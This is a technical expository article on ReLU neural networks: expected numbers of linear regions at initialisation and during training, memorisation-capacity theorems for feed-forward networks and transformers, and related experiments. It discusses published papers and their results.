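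The proof also requires that no two connections share a weight. This excludes convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them. The weights need not be independent, so the theorem can also apply to trained networks. But training could raise the bound by making the gradients or the bias densities much larger.

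Networks with all biases set to zero violate the fourth condition, because each bias has all its probability at a single value. Hanin and Rolnick handle them separately and prove that setting every bias to zero never increases the total number of regions.

A single wide layer of N neurons with d inputs has close to Nᵈ/d! regions, and Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that a deeper network with the same number of neurons should have about as many. Under standard initialisation, the gradients of the weighted sums have the same average spread in every layer, so each neuron should contribute equally to the number of regions, whichever layer it is in. For a network with two inputs and five layers of 32 neurons, the formula gives about 160²/2 = 12,800 regions. The folding construction gives the same architecture more than two trillion.

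The theorem is much less informative for networks with many inputs. If the number of neurons N is smaller than the number of inputs d, its bound is 2ᴺ, which is the number of conceivable patterns. This is true of a 160-neuron network that classifies 784-pixel images, so the useful results for such a network are those about lines and planes through the input space.

A single-layer network has the same number of regions for almost all weights, but in deeper networks the number varies with the weights. Hanin and Rolnick believe that the effect of depth appears in this variation, but they have not proved it.

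### Experiments before and during training

Both papers include experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The networks started with the usual weight variance and biases with a standard deviation of only 0.001.

In the first paper, Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions along lines that each passed through the origin and a randomly chosen training image. They used 100 lines in each of six runs. At initialisation, networks of various shapes had close to one region per neuron. The count fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs. The networks reached test accuracies of 95% to 98%, so learning the task did not require many more regions than they had at initialisation.

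The distance to the nearest boundary moved in the opposite direction, first rising and then falling. Averaged over 10,000 random points, it stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. Individual distances varied by many orders of magnitude. Hanin and Rolnick speculated that networks first learn simple patterns, using larger regions, and later fit individual examples with smaller ones. They said this needed more evidence.

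The second paper reports counts of the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The counts started near N²/2, as predicted, and changed little during training.

A standard digit-recognition task might not need many regions, so they also trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST with some of the labels randomised, which requires memorisation. Randomising more labels led to more regions along a line, but the number never exceeded a small multiple of the 96 predicted at initialisation.

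They then trained networks of the same shape for 2,000 epochs on random points in a plane with random two-class labels. The expected number of regions before training was 96²/2 = 4,608. Networks that memorised more points ended with more regions, until the task became too hard and training failed. With 5,000 points, no learning rate they tried raised the count by more than a small factor.

Starting with larger weights did not increase the number of regions much either. Multiplying every bias by the same number only enlarges or shrinks the pattern of regions, which changes how many lie near the origin but not the total. Multiplying every weight by the same number is equivalent to rescaling the biases by a different factor in each layer. Hanin and Rolnick conjectured that this would roughly preserve the total, and their experiments supported this.

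These networks were small, and later studies have tracked region counts during training in more detail. But even on tasks where extra regions would have been useful, gradient descent did not bring the number of regions close to the exponential maximum.

### Other activation functions

ReLU is not a special case. Goujon and colleagues considered networks with any continuous, piecewise-linear activation function and counted knots, the points on a path where the network's linear formula changes. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected number of knots per unit of length is at most a constant times

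width × depth × activation complexity

Activation complexity depends on how many linear pieces the activation function has. Doubling any of the three factors doubles the bound. But the number of parameters grows faster with width than with depth, so at a fixed number of parameters, a deeper and narrower network has more neurons and can be expected to have more regions along a line.

Exactly how the number of regions depends on the activation function is still uncertain in some cases, such as maxout units, which output the largest of K different weighted sums. Goujon and colleagues proved a bound for these units that grows with K(K − 1)/2, but they conjecture that the true growth is linear in K. According to Huchette and colleagues, Tseran and Montúfar found in 2021 that the expected number of regions in maxout networks behaves much as it does in ReLU networks.

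The proof follows a path through the network. Each layer transforms the path, and the next layer adds knots in proportion to the length of the transformed path. If each layer stretches paths by an average factor of D, the bound for L layers of width W is

λW × (1 + D + D² + … + Dᴸ⁻¹)

where λ is the largest expected number of knots per unit of length from one component of a layer. When D is 1, this is λWL. When D is 2, as in the tent map, it grows exponentially with depth.

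Whether depth matters therefore depends on whether random layers stretch paths. Raghu and colleagues reported in 2017 that path length grows exponentially with depth. But Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick found in 2022 that with the standard weight variance the expected length typically does not grow, and Goujon and colleagues rely on this result. Their bound also assumes that the layers are statistically independent, which stops being true once training begins.

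### Choosing the starting weights

Choosing the initial weights deliberately can give a network more regions than random weights give on average. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization and During Training*, designed a network that starts with 2ᵈ regions, where d is now its depth, and keeps them through the first phase of training.

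They argue that gradient descent has trouble creating regions because small changes to the weights often create none. In one randomly initialised network that they plotted, no neuron in the first two layers switched on or off anywhere in the range of inputs. A tiny change to the weights would not have altered that, so gradient descent had no signal for increasing the number of regions.

Each layer of their network has four neurons. Two form a tent, as in the folding construction, but its peak can be set anywhere between 0 and 1. Each layer still doubles the number of pieces in the zigzag wherever the peaks are. A third neuron adds a scaled copy of each layer's zigzag to a running total, and the fourth supplies a bias that shrinks from layer to layer. The scaling matters because a zigzag is rarely a useful output by itself. For example, if every tent is symmetrical and each zigzag is a quarter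 of the height of the previous one, subtracting them all from y = x gives a curve that approaches x².

In the first phase, which Milkert and colleagues call pretraining, gradient descent can move only the peaks and cannot reduce the number of regions. In the second phase, it adjusts all the weights as usual.

They tested networks with five layers of four neurons on four simple curves, using 500 points between 0 and 1. The table gives the lowest mean squared error from 30 runs with each method.

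| Curve | Random start | Folded start, no pretraining | Folded start with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| x¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Quarter of a sine wave | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| tanh(3x) | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The full method reduced the lowest error by a factor of about 25 to 890. The average errors differed even more, but mainly because around half of the randomly initialised networks failed completely. In those networks, a whole layer had switched off, which blocked further learning.

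These gains do not require an enormous number of regions. The folded network starts with 32, while 20 random neurons produce about 21 over the whole line and fewer between 0 and 1. When straight pieces approximate a smooth curve, the lowest possible mean squared error is roughly proportional to the inverse fourth power of the number of pieces, so four times as many well-placed pieces would reduce it about 256-fold. This is close to the improvement for x³.

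The extra regions did not cause overfitting on these curves. Milkert and colleagues trained networks on only ten points and tested them on ten others in between. The best folded networks had errors 3 to 43 times lower than the best randomly initialised ones, even though the folded networks started with more regions than training points.

The basic design handles only convex or concave functions of one variable, and its pieces have to resemble one another. Combining two of the networks extends the design somewhat, and reduced the error about 14-fold on x³ − x, which is neither convex nor concave over the tested range, and about 43-fold on a function of two variables.

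The advantage disappeared on a large classification task. Milkert and colleagues built their design into the final layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and retrained those layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The modified network was ahead early in training, although it used a different learning rate from the ordinary network. The two finished with comparable accuracy. They suggest that this kind of classification may not need such precise boundaries.

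## Theorems on how many labelled examples a network can memorise

A network's region count is a poor guide to how many arbitrary labels it can store. Separate theorems establish how large a network must be for some setting of its weights to reproduce any given labels on N examples. Whether a network can do this depends on its number of parameters, its depth, the distance between examples and the number of bits in each parameter.

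### A single neuron

A threshold neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has d weights, counting the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Each example splits the space of possible weights along a hyperplane through the origin, with weights on one side giving the example the label 1 and weights on the other giving it 0. N examples cut weight space into regions, each corresponding to one labelling. Counting labellings is therefore the same kind of problem as counting the linear regions of a single layer, with examples in place of neurons.

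Thomas Cover published the answer in 1965. For examples in general position, the number of labellings that the neuron can produce is

K(N, d) = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

where C(n, j) is again the number of ways to choose j things from n. The geometry is much older: Cover and Efron trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826.

A neuron with two inputs and a bias has d = 3. By the formula, it can produce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points and 32 of the 64 labellings of six points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot produce are exclusive-or and its negation.

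Exactly half of all labellings are possible when N = 2d. The bracket then contains the first d of the 2d binomial coefficients C(2d − 1, j). These coefficients are symmetric and add up to 2^(2d−1), so the first d add up to half of that, 2^(2d−2). Doubling this gives 2^(2d−1) of the 2^(2d) labellings.

For large d, the change around this point is abrupt. An approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* implies that a neuron with 1,000 weights can produce about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points, but only about 1.5% of the labellings of 2,100. A large neuron can therefore almost always fit random labels on slightly fewer than two examples per weight, so researchers quote its capacity as two bits per weight. It can fit *every* labelling only up to N = d.

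In 1988 the physicists Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida generalised this limit to neurons that must classify every example with a given margin. Mathematicians have since proved their formula for all non-negative margins, according to *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024). If each weight can only be +1 or −1, it holds at most one bit, and the predicted capacity falls to about 0.833 examples per weight. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) supports that figure as a lower bound.

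### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

A network shatters a set of examples if it can produce every two-class labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For networks with W parameters and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, showed that the largest VC dimension lies between

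c × W L log(W/L) and C × W L log W

for some constants c and C. Unless a network has almost as many layers as parameters, the two bounds grow at the same rate. With the number of parameters fixed, a deeper ReLU network can therefore have a larger VC dimension.

The upper bound comes from fixing m inputs and varying the weights. Weight space divides into cells, and within each cell every output is a polynomial in the weights. Counting the cells and the possible signs of the polynomials shows that the network can produce at most about (mL)^(WL) labellings, up to a constant factor inside the bracket. Shattering the m inputs requires all 2ᵐ labellings, so m cannot be much larger than WL log W. A finer version replaces L with an average depth that counts parameters near the input more heavily, since they affect every later layer.

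The lower bound uses a technique called bit extraction, in which a few weights store many labels as their binary digits. The first part of each input selects one of n stored numbers, and the second part selects one of that number's m digits, which is the label. The network's first layer looks up the number, and the later layers extract its digits until they reach the selected one. The digits can encode any labelling of the nm possible inputs.

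In the simplest version, the network has 2 + n + 32m parameters and at most 3 + 5m layers. With n = 3,200 and m = 100, a network with 6,402 parameters and 503 layers shatters a set of 320,000 examples. That is 50 labels per parameter, but 3,200 of the parameters contain 100 binary digits each.

### Shattering one set and memorising every set

The 320,000 examples in this construction are ideal for the network because their coordinates already specify where to find each label. Memorisation capacity, unlike the VC dimension, requires the network to be able to memorise any set of the given size.

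Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to memorise every set of N distinct points. The network with 6,402 parameters therefore fails on some set of 12,806 points, even though it shatters another set 25 times larger.

The VC dimension still gives a lower bound on the size of network that memorisation requires, because a network can fit every labelling of N points only if its VC dimension is at least N. An older bound puts the VC dimension of a network with W parameters at no more than order W², so memorising N examples takes at least about √N parameters.

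### One or two parameters per example

Zhang and colleagues constructed a network with one hidden layer that fits any N real-valued targets using 2N + d parameters, where d is now the number of inputs. The network projects the examples onto a line on which no two coincide, then uses one ReLU neuron per example, with its kink just before that example.

A network with hidden neurons max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2) can fit three examples at positions 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0 and 1. At x = 1 only the first neuron is active, so its output weight must be 1. At x = 2 the first neuron contributes 2, so the second needs a weight of −2 to bring the total down to 0. At x = 3 the first two contribute 3 − 4 = −1, so the third needs a weight of 2 to bring the total up to 1. Each new neuron corrects the output at one more example without changing it at the earlier ones, so the procedure works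 for any target values.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the neurons among k layers. That reduces the width to order N/k, but the number of weights stays of order N + d.

Other constructions use fewer neurons without saving parameters. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that N/d threshold neurons, rounded up, can fit any two-class labelling of N points in general position in d dimensions, but each neuron has d input weights, so the total is still about N. With two hidden layers, on the order of √N neurons are enough, but two neighbouring layers of that size have on the order of N weights between them.

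### About √N parameters

Sontag's theorem rules out much smaller networks if the examples can be arbitrarily close together. Jonathan Siegel later found that the number of parameters needed still grows linearly with N, even for two-class labels, if the smallest distance between examples is exponentially small in N. Real examples are rarely that close, so later work assumes that all examples lie within a distance r of the origin and at least δ apart.

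Under this assumption, Sejun Park and colleagues reduced the number of parameters to order N^(2/3) in 2020. A year later, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reached about √N, which matches the lower bound from the VC dimension up to logarithmic factors. Their network has a width of only 12 and a depth of about √N. It works in three stages:

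1. The network projects the examples onto a line and stretches the line until neighbouring examples are at least 2 apart. The whole-number part of an example's position then serves as its address.
2. It divides the line into about √N intervals with about √N examples in each. For each interval, its weights encode two very long whole numbers. One strings together the addresses of the examples in the interval, and the other strings together their labels.
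3. The remaining layers unpack one address and one label at a time. When an address matches that of the input, the network outputs the label that goes with it.

The unpacking uses the tent map. The first binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 is 1 if the number is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below, and folding the interval brings the next digit into position. Folding produced many identical copies of a pattern in the region-counting theorems, but here it reads different information out of each stored number.

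#### Depth and the actual size of the saving

The √N result requires a network whose depth grows with the number of examples. Vardi and colleagues showed that if the depth is limited to L, about N/L parameters are enough, which is again close to optimal. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a 50-layer network can therefore memorise a dataset with about one parameter for every 50 examples, however large the dataset is.

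Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extended the construction to adjustable widths. For N examples with C possible labels and a fixed number of inputs, they need

width² × depth² × log(width) ≈ N × (log(1/δ) + log C)

up to a constant factor. In typical cases, the product of width and depth is about √N. Since a fully connected network has roughly width² × depth parameters, narrow and deep networks are the most economical.

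Yang and Yang's theorem states its constants explicitly, so one can check when the saving begins. For a million examples in two classes, with 100 inputs, r = 1 and δ = 0.1, one good choice of settings gives a width of 29 and a depth of 11,179, or about 9.7 million parameters. This is several times more than the construction with one hidden layer needs. With these constants, the deep network becomes smaller only above ten million examples. Yang and Yang did not try to minimise the constants, so a better construction could lower this threshold, but the √N in the theorem does not describe networks of ordinary size.

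#### Transformers

The same growth rate holds for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It processes each token with feed-forward layers and combines information across tokens with self-attention layers. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that about √N parameters are enough to memorise one label for each of N token sequences, and that no transformer can do it with substantially fewer.

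Their construction needs only one self-attention layer, which only averages its inputs. A feed-forward network first turns each token into a number, chosen so that different sequences have different averages. A second feed-forward network then maps each average to its label. Sequence length hardly affects the number of parameters, because the transformer applies the same weights to every token. An ordinary feed-forward network would need separate input weights for every position.

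The averaging ignores word order, so two sequences that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token must have the same label. If every token in each of the N sequences of length n has its own label, there are nN labels to store, and the requirement rises to about √(nN) parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that this is close to optimal for a simplified form of attention in which each token attends only to its best match. It is not known whether this is also true for standard attention.

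### How many bits each parameter must contain

A network with 1,000 parameters can store a million arbitrary two-class labels only if its parameters have an average of at least 1,000 bits each. In general, W parameters of B bits each can fit all two-class labellings of at most WB examples. This limit comes from counting the possible parameter settings, as did the earlier limit on networks with three-valued weights.

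The √N constructions meet the information-counting requirement of about N bits because they use about √N parameters with about √N bits in each. They reduce the number of parameters but not the total amount of stored information.

Vardi and colleagues proved that, with B bits per parameter, about N/B parameters are both necessary and sufficient to memorise N labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, for any B up to √N. Precision beyond √N bits does not reduce the number of parameters further, because the VC bound of order W² for a network with W parameters applies even to weights with infinitely many digits.

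Parameters usually have 16 or 32 bits in practice, so memorising a million labels takes at least 62,500 or 31,250 parameters, respectively. At any fixed precision, this minimum grows in proportion to N.

More precision would not help a shallow network much. Bartlett and colleagues showed that a network can tell odd from even among the whole numbers below 2ᵐ only if m is at most of order L log(W/L). Telling odd from even here amounts to reading the last of m binary digits, so reading far into a long number takes many layers.

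Training would also have to find these weights. Changing the thousandth binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 changes the number by 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so later layers would have to magnify that difference by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to change a label. Standard initialisation keeps a network's slopes far smaller than this. Vardi and colleagues left open whether gradient descent can memorise N examples with substantially fewer than N parameters. In most measurements on trained transformers, storage has grown in proportion to the number of parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports better scaling after longer and more carefully tuned training.

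### Counting functions

*The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) defines capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions an architecture can compute as its weights vary. This definition does not refer to a training set. To keep the number of functions finite, Baldi and Vershynin considered networks of threshold neurons whose inputs are all 0 or 1.

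Let n₁ be the number of inputs, n_L the number of outputs and the numbers in between the widths of the hidden layers. The capacity is then, within a constant factor,

C(n₁, …, n_L) ≈ the sum over k from 1 to L − 1 of min(n₁, …, n_k) × n_k × n_{k+1}

The sum itself is an upper bound if every layer before the output has at least four neurons. The matching lower bound also requires that no layer be too small compared with the logarithm of the size of any later layer.

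Each term is the number of weights between two layers, multiplied by the size of the narrowest layer so far. The narrowest layer matters because a layer of q threshold neurons has at most 2^q possible outputs, which limits how many distinct inputs later layers can receive.

For 200 inputs, 400 hidden neurons and one output, the formula gives a limit of 200 × 200 × 400 + 200 × 400 × 1 = 16,080,000 bits. The network has 80,400 weights, so the limit is 200 bits per weight. It holds even if the weights have infinite precision, because two sets of weights that compute the same function cannot be told apart by their outputs.

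Cover's figure of two bits per weight measures how many random labels a neuron can fit, while Baldi and Vershynin's capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions a network can compute. A single neuron with 200 binary inputs can compute up to 2^40,000 functions, so identifying one of them can take about 40,000 bits. These are still a tiny fraction of the possible labellings of all 2²⁰⁰ inputs. The neuron can fit every labelling of at most 201 examples, and random labels on about 402 examples in general position. A network that can fit every labelling of N examples must be able to compute at least 2ᴺ functions, so Baldi and Vershynin's capacity is an upper limit on N. This limit can be far above the largest N the network can achieve.

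Depth affects threshold networks differently from ReLU networks. With n₁ inputs and W weights, the capacity is at most about n₁W at any depth, and a network reaches this level if no hidden layer is narrower than the input. If the total number of neurons is fixed and the L layers are equally wide, the capacity falls in proportion to 1/L². The VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth. A threshold neuron outputs only 0 or 1, so it cannot encode many bits in one number for later layers to decode, as a ReLU neuron can.

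Baldi and Vershynin suggest that deep networks tend not to overfit partly because they compute fewer functions than shallow networks with the same number of neurons, and those functions are more regular. Their argument is about threshold networks and does not apply directly to ReLU networks, whose VC dimension can grow with depth.

### Memorising a neighbourhood around each example

All the memorisation theorems above require the right label only at the exact position of each example. A network could meet this requirement and still change its answer after a tiny change to the input. Robust memorisation requires the same label throughout a ball around each example.

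Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measured the size of the balls by a robustness ratio ρ, which is the radius divided by half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. At ρ = 0 only the examples themselves matter, and at ρ = 1 some balls with different labels would touch. The following numbers of parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and the d weights that any network needs to read its inputs:

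| Robustness ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) |
| Above 1/(5√d) | N d² ρ⁴ |

In the middle range, the network may still give the wrong label in an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball.

Robustness therefore requires almost no extra parameters in the first range, but that range is tiny. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, it ends at a ratio of 1 in 8.4 million. At a ratio of 1/140, where the middle range ends, the sufficient number of parameters is already proportional to N. The √N constructions pack the examples so tightly that they leave hardly any margin around each one.

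Robustness also requires a wider network. A width of 7 is enough to memorise any number of examples without robustness, according to *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025). With balls of a fixed size, the width must grow with the logarithm of N, and this is also sufficient if the balls are small enough. Larger balls need much more width. Kim and colleagues proved that for some datasets the first hidden layer must have at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) neurons, which is 196 for the 784-pixel images at ρ = 0.5.

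The proof gives one label to the origin and another to the d points at distance 1 from it, one along each axis. The output of a first layer of m neurons depends on at most m independent directions, and moving an input orthogonally to them does not change it. If m is too small, at least one of the d points lies so close to one of these orthogonal directions that the ball around it and the ball around the origin contain inputs with the same first-layer output. Later layers cannot then give those inputs different labels.

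When there are more examples than inputs, this minimum width matches the width the constructions use for large ρ, up to logarithmic factors. The number of parameters needed is less certain. At ρ = 1/(5√d), the best lower bound is about √N + d, while the best construction uses about N, and nobody has shown which is closer to the number required.

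## Counts of linear regions as networks train

Training changes a network's weights, which changes the number and position of its linear regions. The count can rise or fall, depending on the data, where researchers count, and how long training has run. On tasks that a network can learn, the count over a fixed area sometimes dips in the first few epochs, then climbs to about twice its starting value. A network memorising random labels can gain even more regions, but it can lose almost all of them if there are too many labels. Close to the training examples, region boundaries can become sparse again long after the network has fitted its data.

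### Ways of counting regions

Linear regions are easiest to count along a straight line. Qi and colleagues' algorithm starts with a segment of the line as a single interval. Each first-layer neuron switches at most once within it, and the algorithm cuts the interval at that point. It then repeats this for each later layer, inside every interval it has made so far. The count is exact, but it leaves out every region that the line misses, and in a plane the line can miss nearly all of them. The algorithm also cuts wherever a neuron switches, even if a later layer keeps the switch from affecting the output, so strictly speaking it counts activation patterns rather than linear regions.

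For networks with two or three inputs, Qi and colleagues search a whole box within the input space. They start from one region, work out which neurons' boundaries form its walls, and cross each wall by switching the corresponding neuron on or off. They add each new region that reaches into the box to a list and cross its walls in turn, until they find no more. The search finds every region in the box but doesn't cover the rest of the input space. The computation it needs rises steeply with the number of inputs. A network with three layers of 32 neurons begins training with about 1,150 regions in a box with two inputs and about 12,650 in one with three.

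Networks that process images have hundreds of inputs or more, so researchers often count the linear regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space instead of the whole space. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*) pass a plane through three images from different classes and count the regions on it exactly. Most points on such a plane are blends of the three images that don't resemble any real example. The count also misses boundaries that are close to an image in directions outside the plane.

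Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, sampled points around individual examples by taking a small step forwards and backwards along random directions at right angles to one another. They passed these points through the network and counted the neurons that were on for some points and off for others. In the first layer, this detects every boundary that crosses the shape with those points as corners. Each layer can bend the shape, so its corners describe it less well in later layers. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large steps but stayed low for steps of up to 0.014.

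This method counts boundaries instead of regions. Ten straight boundaries can divide a flat neighbourhood into as few as 11 regions or as many as 56. The method also covers only some of the possible directions. Humayun and colleagues used 25 directions for their convolutional networks, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, calculate a density without tracing any boundaries. They add a little random noise to the biases of a network and define its local complexity as the expected area of boundary per unit of volume, averaged over the data. This is approximately

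the sum over neurons i of the average of |∇zᵢ(x)| × ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) × gᵢ(x)

Here zᵢ(x) is the neuron's weighted sum before the bias, and ∇zᵢ(x) is its gradient with respect to the input. ρᵢ is the probability density of the level at which the noisy neuron switches, and gᵢ(x) is 1 if the neuron can affect the output at x and 0 otherwise. As in the calculation for random networks, a neuron is likely to switch near x if its sum changes quickly there and is close to the switching level. Researchers can estimate the average from a sample of data in any number of dimensions, but its value depends on how much noise they add.

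### Tasks that the network can learn

Qi and colleagues trained three-layer networks for 100 epochs on two artificial datasets, each with 1,000 points in a plane. One consists of two interlocking crescents and the other of five classes arranged in concentric rings.

| Data | Width of each layer | Regions before training | Lowest recorded count | Regions after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 16 | 206 | 198 | 467 |
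| Crescents | 32 | 1,151 | 1,151 | 1,725 |
| Crescents | 64 | 4,112 | 3,803 | 7,082 |
| Rings | 16 | 207 | 174 | 436 |
| Rings | 32 | 1,154 | 1,154 | 2,505 |
| Rings | 64 | 4,113 | 4,113 | 8,579 |

The count dipped first in three of the six cases, but in all six it ended at 1.5 to 2.3 times its starting value. Hanin and Rolnick had seen a similar dip and recovery along lines through MNIST images, though their counts ended close to where they started.

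### Random labels

To make the task harder, Qi and colleagues scattered points at random over a square, gave them random labels and increased the number of points. Their network had three layers of 32 neurons. They trained it with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, and counted every region in the square. These are averages over five runs:

| Training points | Epoch 0 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 10,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
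|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 938 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,030 | 1,288 | 2,233 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 796 | 289 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 41 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

Every network had lost linear regions by epoch 10. With up to 2,000 points, the count then rose above its starting value. With 5,000 points, it fell to a low of 74 at epoch 500 and later recovered about half of the loss. With 10,000 points, it never rose above 105 after epoch 100.

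As the task gets harder, the number of linear regions rises, peaks at 500 points, and then falls. Qi and colleagues call this loss of regions expressivity saturation, although the term suggests that the count levels off.

With batches of 32, an epoch takes 7 updates for 200 points and 313 for 10,000, so the networks in different rows received different amounts of training per epoch. This does not explain the gap in region counts, because the network trained on 10,000 points had 44 regions after about 313,000 updates, while the one trained on 200 points had 2,436 after 350,000.

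The region counts of the five runs are also suspiciously close before training, with standard deviations of at most three regions. Independently initialised networks of this size would normally differ far more, so these runs probably began with nearly the same weights. If so, the small spread is little evidence of how networks with other initial weights would behave.

Qi and colleagues plot training accuracy but do not tabulate it. They report that accuracy and loss follow different courses for larger samples, and that with 10,000 points the network fails to form an effective decision boundary. The region count alone implies a poor fit, because the boundary between two classes inside a region can only be a straight line, and with 41 regions the average region contains 244 randomly labelled points.

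#### Three inputs

With three inputs the effect was much weaker, although these runs lasted only 100 epochs:

| Training points | Three layers of 16, starting from about 868 regions | Three layers of 32, starting from about 12,657 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,281 | 12,209 |
| 30,000 | 1,160 | 11,879 |
| 50,000 | 965 | 8,579 |
| 70,000 | 695 | 7,658 |
| 100,000 | 608 | 6,163 |

More points again meant fewer regions, but the larger network kept about half its regions even with 100,000 points. With two inputs and 10,000 points, 96% of the regions had disappeared by the same epoch.

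### A capacity limit or a failure of optimisation

The collapse could mean that the network has run out of capacity. With two outputs, the network of three layers of 32 units has 2,274 parameters. By Sontag's theorem, there are sets of more than 4,549 points that a network of this size cannot memorise, and the collapse begins between 2,000 and 5,000 points. A random set need not be one of those, but it is quite possible that no choice of weights would fit all 10,000 labels.

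Even if the network could not fit every label, however, it would not have to lose regions. The folding construction can produce at least 34 million regions in this architecture, so 41 is far below the geometric limit. The smaller network with three inputs has 642 parameters, too few to memorise every set of more than 1,285 points. Its number of regions still grew by almost 50% when it was trained on 10,000 randomly labelled points.

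The number of regions also collapsed in larger networks. Qi and colleagues added a connection that passes the first layer's output directly to the end of the third, and trained networks of three widths on 10,000 points in the plane. At epoch 10,000, the networks with layers 16, 32 and 64 neurons wide had 48, 115 and 98 regions, respectively. The widest network thus ended with fewer regions than the one half as wide. It has 8,642 parameters, well above the minimum of about 5,000 that Sontag's theorem requires for 10,000 labels, though exceeding that minimum does not prove that it could fit them.

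The number of regions also depended on the training method. With 5,000 points and the standard setup, the network had 452 regions at epoch 10,000. Switching to Xavier random initialisation raised this to 579, and replacing Adam with ordinary stochastic gradient descent raised it to 962. Qi and colleagues place all three results in the "collapsed regime", but 962 is only 16% below the starting count. The architecture was the same in all three cases, so its representational capacity cannot explain the difference.

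#### The 16-piece target

A simpler experiment distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. Qi and colleagues trained networks with one input and three equally wide layers to reproduce functions with a known number of linear pieces. They tried widths from 2 to 64 and counted a run as successful if its error never exceeded 0.02 on a fine grid. The table gives the smallest network that succeeded in all three runs, next to the smallest that the bound on pieces along a line allows.

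| Pieces in the target | Neurons required by the bound | Neurons needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 108 |
| 8 | 3 | 150 |
| 12 | 4 | 138 |
| 16 | 5 | 144 |
| 24 | 6 | No success with up to 192 |
| 32 | 7 | No success with up to 192 |

The bound exaggerates the shortfall, since five neurons may not be enough for an arbitrary 16-piece function, but 48 neurons in three layers of 16 are enough. In the first layer, one neuron can pass the input along while the other 15 each supply a kink. A neuron in the second layer can combine these into the target function, plus a constant that keeps the total positive. The third layer passes the result on, and the output subtracts the constant. In the same way, three layers of 32 can represent any 32-piece function. Training needed three times as many neurons as this construction uses for 16 pieces, and failed with twice as many as it uses for 32,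 so these failures come from optimisation.

The random-label collapse probably has a similar cause, although demanding too much of the network may trigger it. A network that gives both classes equal probability everywhere needs only one region. When the points are dense, neighbours with opposite labels push the local formula in opposite directions, so small adjustments do little better than predicting equal probabilities. Gradient descent may then settle close to that solution, with most of the boundaries moving out of the square. In the terms Arpit and colleagues introduced, the network's effective capacity falls short even though its representational capacity is unchanged.

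### Changes to the architecture and the training method

According to a summary by Qi and colleagues, Xiao Zhang and Dongrui Wu found in 2020 that networks trained with different optimisation techniques can have very different linear regions even when their test accuracy is similar. More recent studies have measured the effects of several such techniques separately.

#### Skip connections

A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one, bypassing the layers in between. For each of six small architectures, Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, initialised 50 networks with skip connections and 50 without, and counted all their regions. Networks with six layers of five neurons averaged 206.8 regions with skip connections and 117.7 without. With three layers of six neurons, the averages were 137.6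 and 115.7. When they trained networks with five layers of four neurons on functions of two variables, those with skip connections had more regions at every stage.

Joyce and Verschelde suggest that a skip connection lets a layer draw boundaries based on two earlier layers at once. The bottleneck effect may also contribute, since a skip connection can restore information about the input that narrow layers lose. This explanation would fit the much larger gain in the deeper networks.

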